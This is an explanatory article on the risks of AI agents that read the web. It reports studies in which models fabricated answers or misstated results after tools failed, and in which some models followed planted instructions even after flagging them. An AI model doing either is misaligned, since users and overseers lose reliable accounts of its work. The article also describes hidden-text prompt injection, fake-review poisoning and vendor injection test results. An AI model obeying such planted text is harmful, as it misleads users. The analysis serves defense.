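The reputation group is a greater risk to someone researching headphones than the 13 attempts at theft. The group includes 1,040 instructions that promote a product or other content and 502 that demand a positive review.

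The small share from user comments is less reassuring for an agent that reads Reddit or X, because Common Crawl contains little material from behind logins, such as social media feeds. The study also counts page addresses, not comments, and a single address can hold a thousand comments, so it gives no rate per comment or post. Neither this study nor the GitHub census shows what an agent would encounter in a logged-in feed that it reads with a session cookie.

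### Why plain text makes models easier to fool

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They asked each model to summarize the page around each instruction, in four formats, for 5,200 trials in all. In 81 trials (1.6%), the model followed the instruction instead of summarizing the page.

| Format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
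|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, without the HTML tags | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | The page's code plus technical data from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to eight billion parameters did worst, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The researchers' explanation is that plain text lacks the clues in HTML that a passage is hidden.

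Errors account for part of the difference, because some HTML pages were too long for a model to take in. Excluding failed trials raises the HTML rate to about 1.4%, still only about a third of the rate for plain text. But the small models, which were the easiest to fool, also failed most often on long pages, so even the corrected figure may make HTML look safer than it is.

A page about headphones might include a paragraph in white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to call the headphones the best on the market. A person sees a blank space. An assistant that reads the HTML also gets the color setting, which it can take as a warning. If a tool only strips the tags before passing the page on, the assistant gets the paragraph as normal text.

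Aggregated channels often flatten pages in this way because plain text is short and takes little compute to process. The results suggest that such a tool should delete whatever a visitor wouldn't see before converting the page to text. It could also pass on a snapshot, which had the same compliance rate as HTML and far fewer errors. Neither change helps with instructions written openly in a Reddit comment.

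The trials measured only changes to a summary, such as a model switching to German because the page told it to. They don't show whether an agent with tools would do something harmful. In six cases, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

### Developers' own test results

AI companies publish results from their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. Digital Applied (2026) gives a June result for Claude Fable 5. For comparison, the table also includes Claude Opus 5's Gray Swan result from The Decoder.

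| Model | Type of attack | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
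| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Progress is clearest where two models were given the same test. The adaptive coding attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, five times the rate for Fable 5, and attacks in Gray Swan's test succeeded against Opus 4.8 5.5% of the time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Claude Mythos 5.1's system card, reports that resistance improved again in that model.

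OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injections and 99.99% for direct ones, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The indirect score implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which looks slightly worse than Opus 5's 2.0%, but the tests differ, and a percentage alone doesn't show how many tries the attacker had.

None of these figures can be compared with the 19% and the zeros from the GitHub replay. In the replay, each model saw each of 43 fixed texts once, and the texts were written with other agents in mind. In the adaptive tests, the attacker keeps adjusting the text to the model being tested, so a failure rate of 0.41% there may be a better result than zero in the replay. The tests also define a successful attack differently. The replay counted a single request to an imitation tool, while a test in a browser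 or coding environment may require the agent to complete several steps.

The models also differ. The table does not include Luna, the only one that the posted attacks fooled, and a maintainer who uses a small model to sort issues can't rely on a score from Opus 5 or Fable 5.

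## One question through several channels: how reliable the retrieved answer is

An agent that ignores every planted instruction can still give a wrong answer, because the posts it reads may be incomplete, out of date or false. Suppose a user asks what people say about a new software update, and the agent checks a search index, a Reddit thread, posts on X, the transcript of a YouTube review and the project's GitHub issues. Each channel can change which opinions the agent sees, often without producing an error.

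### Five incomplete samples

A search index returns pages in an order its operator has chosen, with a short excerpt from each. Older pages with many links often rank above new ones, so the agent may read complaints about a previous version of the software. The index also works from stored copies, which may predate the latest patch.

Sometimes an agent reads only a search engine's excerpt of a page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied three open-source research agents that request web pages with a simple program. Reddit blocks such requests, so by default these agents read only the excerpt, which is about 25 words long. The full threads typically ran from 2,000 to 19,000 characters, and the excerpt is about 1.5% of a 10,000-character thread.

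An agent that retrieves a whole Reddit thread may still discard part of it. Co-STORM, one of the three agents, cuts the combined text from all its sources to 1,000 words per round. If a tool cuts a thread from the bottom, the agent loses the late replies, which may include the one explaining that a restart fixes the problem. When an author has deleted a comment, the live page shows a placeholder and the replies lose their context. An archive may still have the comment, but it may also have spam that moderators removed. If Reddit requires a login, the login page can arrive with a success code, so the software treats it as content.

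On X, results sorted by popularity differ from results sorted by date. A search returns individual posts without the conversation around them, so an agent can mistake a sarcastic "great update" for praise. If the session cookie has expired, some programs return an empty list, which looks the same as when nobody has posted.

YouTube's automatic captions can mishear a version number or turn "can't recommend" into "can recommend". They also leave out whatever a reviewer shows on screen but doesn't say. Even a perfect transcript gives only one reviewer's opinion, which is a poor answer to a question about users in general.

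GitHub's command-line program lists 30 open issues by default, so it leaves out bugs that maintainers recently fixed and closed, even those that may have affected thousands of people. The list also overrepresents problems, because people file issues when something breaks. Even an agent that reads every issue correctly cannot tell from them what share of users had a problem.

### When a fallback changes the sample

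When an aggregated channel such as By-Reach falls back on a second backend, that backend may collect a different kind of material from the first.

Imagine that on Monday the agent reads 200 comments directly from Reddit, and 40 of them (20%) are complaints. On Tuesday Reddit blocks the agent, so it falls back to searching an index for "update problem". The search returns ten excerpts, seven of them complaints. If the agent doesn't mention the switch, it may report that complaints rose from 20% to 70% overnight, even though users' opinions haven't changed.

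A fallback is still useful because even seven complaints can help identify what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The agent should name the backend it used, and compare percentages over time only if they came from the same backend and the same query.

### The odds of a complete answer

If the agent fetches each source correctly nine times in ten, and failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

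0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

There is about a 33% chance that exactly one source fails and about an 8% chance that two or more fail. With ten sources, the chance that none fails falls to 35%.

Real failures are often linked. If all five backends share a network connection and fail only when that connection fails, all five results arrive 90% of the time and none arrive the other 10%. Linked failures like this are easier to notice than a single missing source, because the other four sources still supply enough text for a fluent answer.

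In that case the agent should give the answer it has and state what is missing. For the software update, its notes might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source | What happened | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Ten excerpts, three from before the release | Used seven excerpts without opening the pages |
| Reddit | Text cut off | Read 40 of 212 comments, highest-voted first |
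| X | Login expired | Read no posts |
| YouTube | Automatic captions only | Read one review, wording may contain errors |
| GitHub | Default list | Read 30 open issues and no closed ones |

If an agent fails to log in to X and reads no posts, but reports that it found no complaints there, it wrongly treats the failed login as evidence in the software's favor.

### What agents do when a tool fails

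Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools during 30 tasks that involved files, databases and web requests. They tested four models over 2,100 runs and compared each final answer with the correct one. The agents still got the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% they stated a wrong answer as fact.

The type of failure mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs, against 13.2% when it returned an error saying that a login was required. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total instead of the correct $48,750. In a test that varied only the content of the failed result, agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when given misleading partial data and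 in 16.0% when given a plain denial.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper effect in a second experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given questions that it could answer only with a tool, and every tool returned something unusable. The model answered dishonestly 14.1% of the time, either stating a value the result didn't support or inventing a reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, 18.6% when it returned outdated results marked as successful, and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value.

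Cut-off text was the worst failure in Kaynar and colleagues' study but led to only 3.5% dishonest answers in Sethi and colleagues' test. The likely reason is that Sethi and colleagues cut the text before the value the model needed, which made the gap obvious. The half-empty sales table in the other study still contained enough numbers for the model to add up. A Reddit thread that stops after 40 comments is more like the sales table.

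Both studies simulated failures, and neither tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may detect more of them. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models that Kaynar and colleagues tested, fabricated information in 5.5% of runs overall but in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

### How often the cited source supports the answer

Even when retrieval works, the model can misreport what it read. In an early 2025 test described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. A Google search for any of the excerpts found the article within the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT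 got 134 of its 200 wrong and signaled doubt in only 15 responses. Some tools linked to republished copies of articles, and 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages.

Few people use AI search to identify a quotation, so those rates don't apply to ordinary questions. In a more realistic test later that year, the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, including invented details and outdated information, according to the press release, EBU (2025). Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The EBU saw improvement since an earlier BBC study but warned that the results weren't directly comparable.

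By 2026 most links cited by AI models worked, but the linked page often failed to support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports and used an AI judge to compare each cited sentence with its source. Among the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links opened. Sources supported between 39% of claims (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). *DeepTRACE* (2025) measured citation accuracy of 40% to 80% in research agents.

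Newer models did not consistently do better:

| Earlier model | Claims supported | Later model | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% |

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources. This is a concern for a tool promoted for reaching a dozen platforms at once.

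Their scoring is strict, though. A link at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and the judge fails any claim whose support is unclear. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the scores measure how far a reader can rely on the links, not how often the reports are wrong.

Recent models look better in tests of well-known falsehoods. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

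*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, analyzed models' answers to 22 questions repeated daily. No model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented old information as current. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published corrections. A complaint about a software update is unlikely to get a published correction.

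### False posts that contain no instructions

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. He had made up the contest. Within 24 hours Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that others use the same trick. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, which makes it easy to dominate. A software update is also easy to dominate in its first hours, when there are few genuine posts to compete with a false one.

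Companies sell this kind of influence. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster exposed operators who planted fake reviews and got a nonexistent brand into the top recommendations of popular Chinese assistants within hours. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how well the technique works, using saved copies of web pages so that nothing false went online. They saved ten search results for each of 225 real products, replaced the main brand in some of the pages with an invented one, and asked 12 models for a recommendation.

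With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. With one altered page in first place, the most vulnerable models recommended it 27% of the time, but with the same page lower down, the tested models did so only 1% to 4% of the time. The average rate was lowest where the models already had information about the real brands, as with phones (23%), and highest for restaurants (82%). A new update is more like the restaurant case, since the model can't have learned about it in training.

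Switching reasoning on raised the invented brand's success rate by 9 and 18 percentage points in two models tested with and without it. When the altered pages misled a model, its answer also tended to mention community approval that didn't appear in those pages.

This experiment assumes that the false pages already rank highly. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent would find them. They chose Reddit threads and similar pages that kept appearing for related questions, and added a sentence about an invented product to the copy the agent received. With one altered page per topic, the three agents retrieved it in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the resulting reports mentioned the product. For Co-STORM, that works out at

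0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.31

or 31% of all runs. The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so current systems may be harder to fool. But after Zhang and colleagues publicized an early version, a Reddit community about medical supplements recognized that it was a target of such posts and changed its moderation.

### Why injection defenses miss it

Most defenses against indirect prompt injection look for instructions in the text or for actions the user didn't request. A fake review has no instructions, and an agent that quotes it is doing what the user asked. Narrow permissions and sandboxes don't help either, because the attacker only needs to change the answer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) notes that an agent can reject a hostile instruction and still use fabricated evidence.

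Filters for false content have drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues could block their attack by dropping all user-written pages, but this made the reports worse and would leave no sources for a question about what users say. Luo and Chen tried telling models to be skeptical, but the commercial models were then fooled more often, by an average of 24 percentage points. Two consensus-based filters suppressed 52% to 79% of legitimate recommendations. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the fakes.

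### Five posts, one origin

It is tempting to trust a complaint that appears on all five channels. How much the agreement is worth depends on whether the posts are independent. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the update drains batteries, and a post making that claim is three times as likely to appear if it is true. Five independent posts multiply the odds by

3⁵ = 243

which makes the claim 99.6% likely. If four of the posts merely repeat the first, the odds rise only to three to one, or 75%. If a competitor paid for all five, they may be worth nothing.

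Honest people create the same problem. If a YouTuber reads out a Reddit thread about one person's battery test, someone links the video on X, and a GitHub user cites both, the agent has four sources that all rely on the same test. Rewording the question may not help, because the same pages keep coming back. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a product comparison.

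*ANTIDOTE* (2026) proposes a defense that merges repeated claims instead of counting posts, which limits what an attacker gains by repeating a claim. But merging could also hide useful information, since 500 people who each saw the same crash on their own computers are much better evidence than one. An agent should therefore look for signs of separate experience, such as different devices or error logs, and for signs of copying, such as shared links, similar wording or a burst of posts from new accounts. A careful attacker can still fake separate experiences and hide the copying.

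### Checks that catch some of these errors

Explicit failure messages have the best evidence behind them. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval had succeeded, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined told the model what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues also suggest having the tool turn hidden failures into visible errors. A Reddit backend could recognize a login page and return an error, or report that it returned 40 of 212 comments.

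A general request for honesty is less effective. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, it reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it made no improvement when the data was partial, a case in which the model may not detect that anything is missing.

A retrieval log lets a person or a program check the answer afterwards. For each request it should record:

- the query, the time and the backend, including any fallback
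- how many items came back, and how many the platform said there were
- whether any text was cut off
- the identifier and date of each post

The software should write the log, because the model's account of what it read may be wrong. Kaynar and colleagues tested a related check, in which a second model and ordinary code compared the agent's work with what its tools had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the data was partial, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows in the record. The log therefore also needs the platform's own count, so that missing rows can be detected.

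Links to the exact post let the user see the context, but agents sometimes invent them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked links from ten models and agents. Between 3% and 13% of the links had no trace in a large web archive and had probably never existed. When three models could use a link-checking tool and correct their answers, dead links fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because sites blocked it.

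Reddit links are particularly hard to verify because the site limits automated checks, and they made up 18% of GPT-5.1's links. Rao and colleagues counted them as working after checking some by hand. Counting them all as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%. Even a working link doesn't prove the claim, so the agent should add a short quotation that software can search for in the text the backend returned.

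A developer can find out what an unofficial backend misses by running the same search through the official API and comparing the post identifiers. If the API returns 100 posts from X and the backend finds 70 of them, the backend has missed at least 30. Retrieving those 100 posts through the API costs 50 cents at X's spring 2026 price. However, the API may have gaps of its own, and it returns paid reviews along with real ones.
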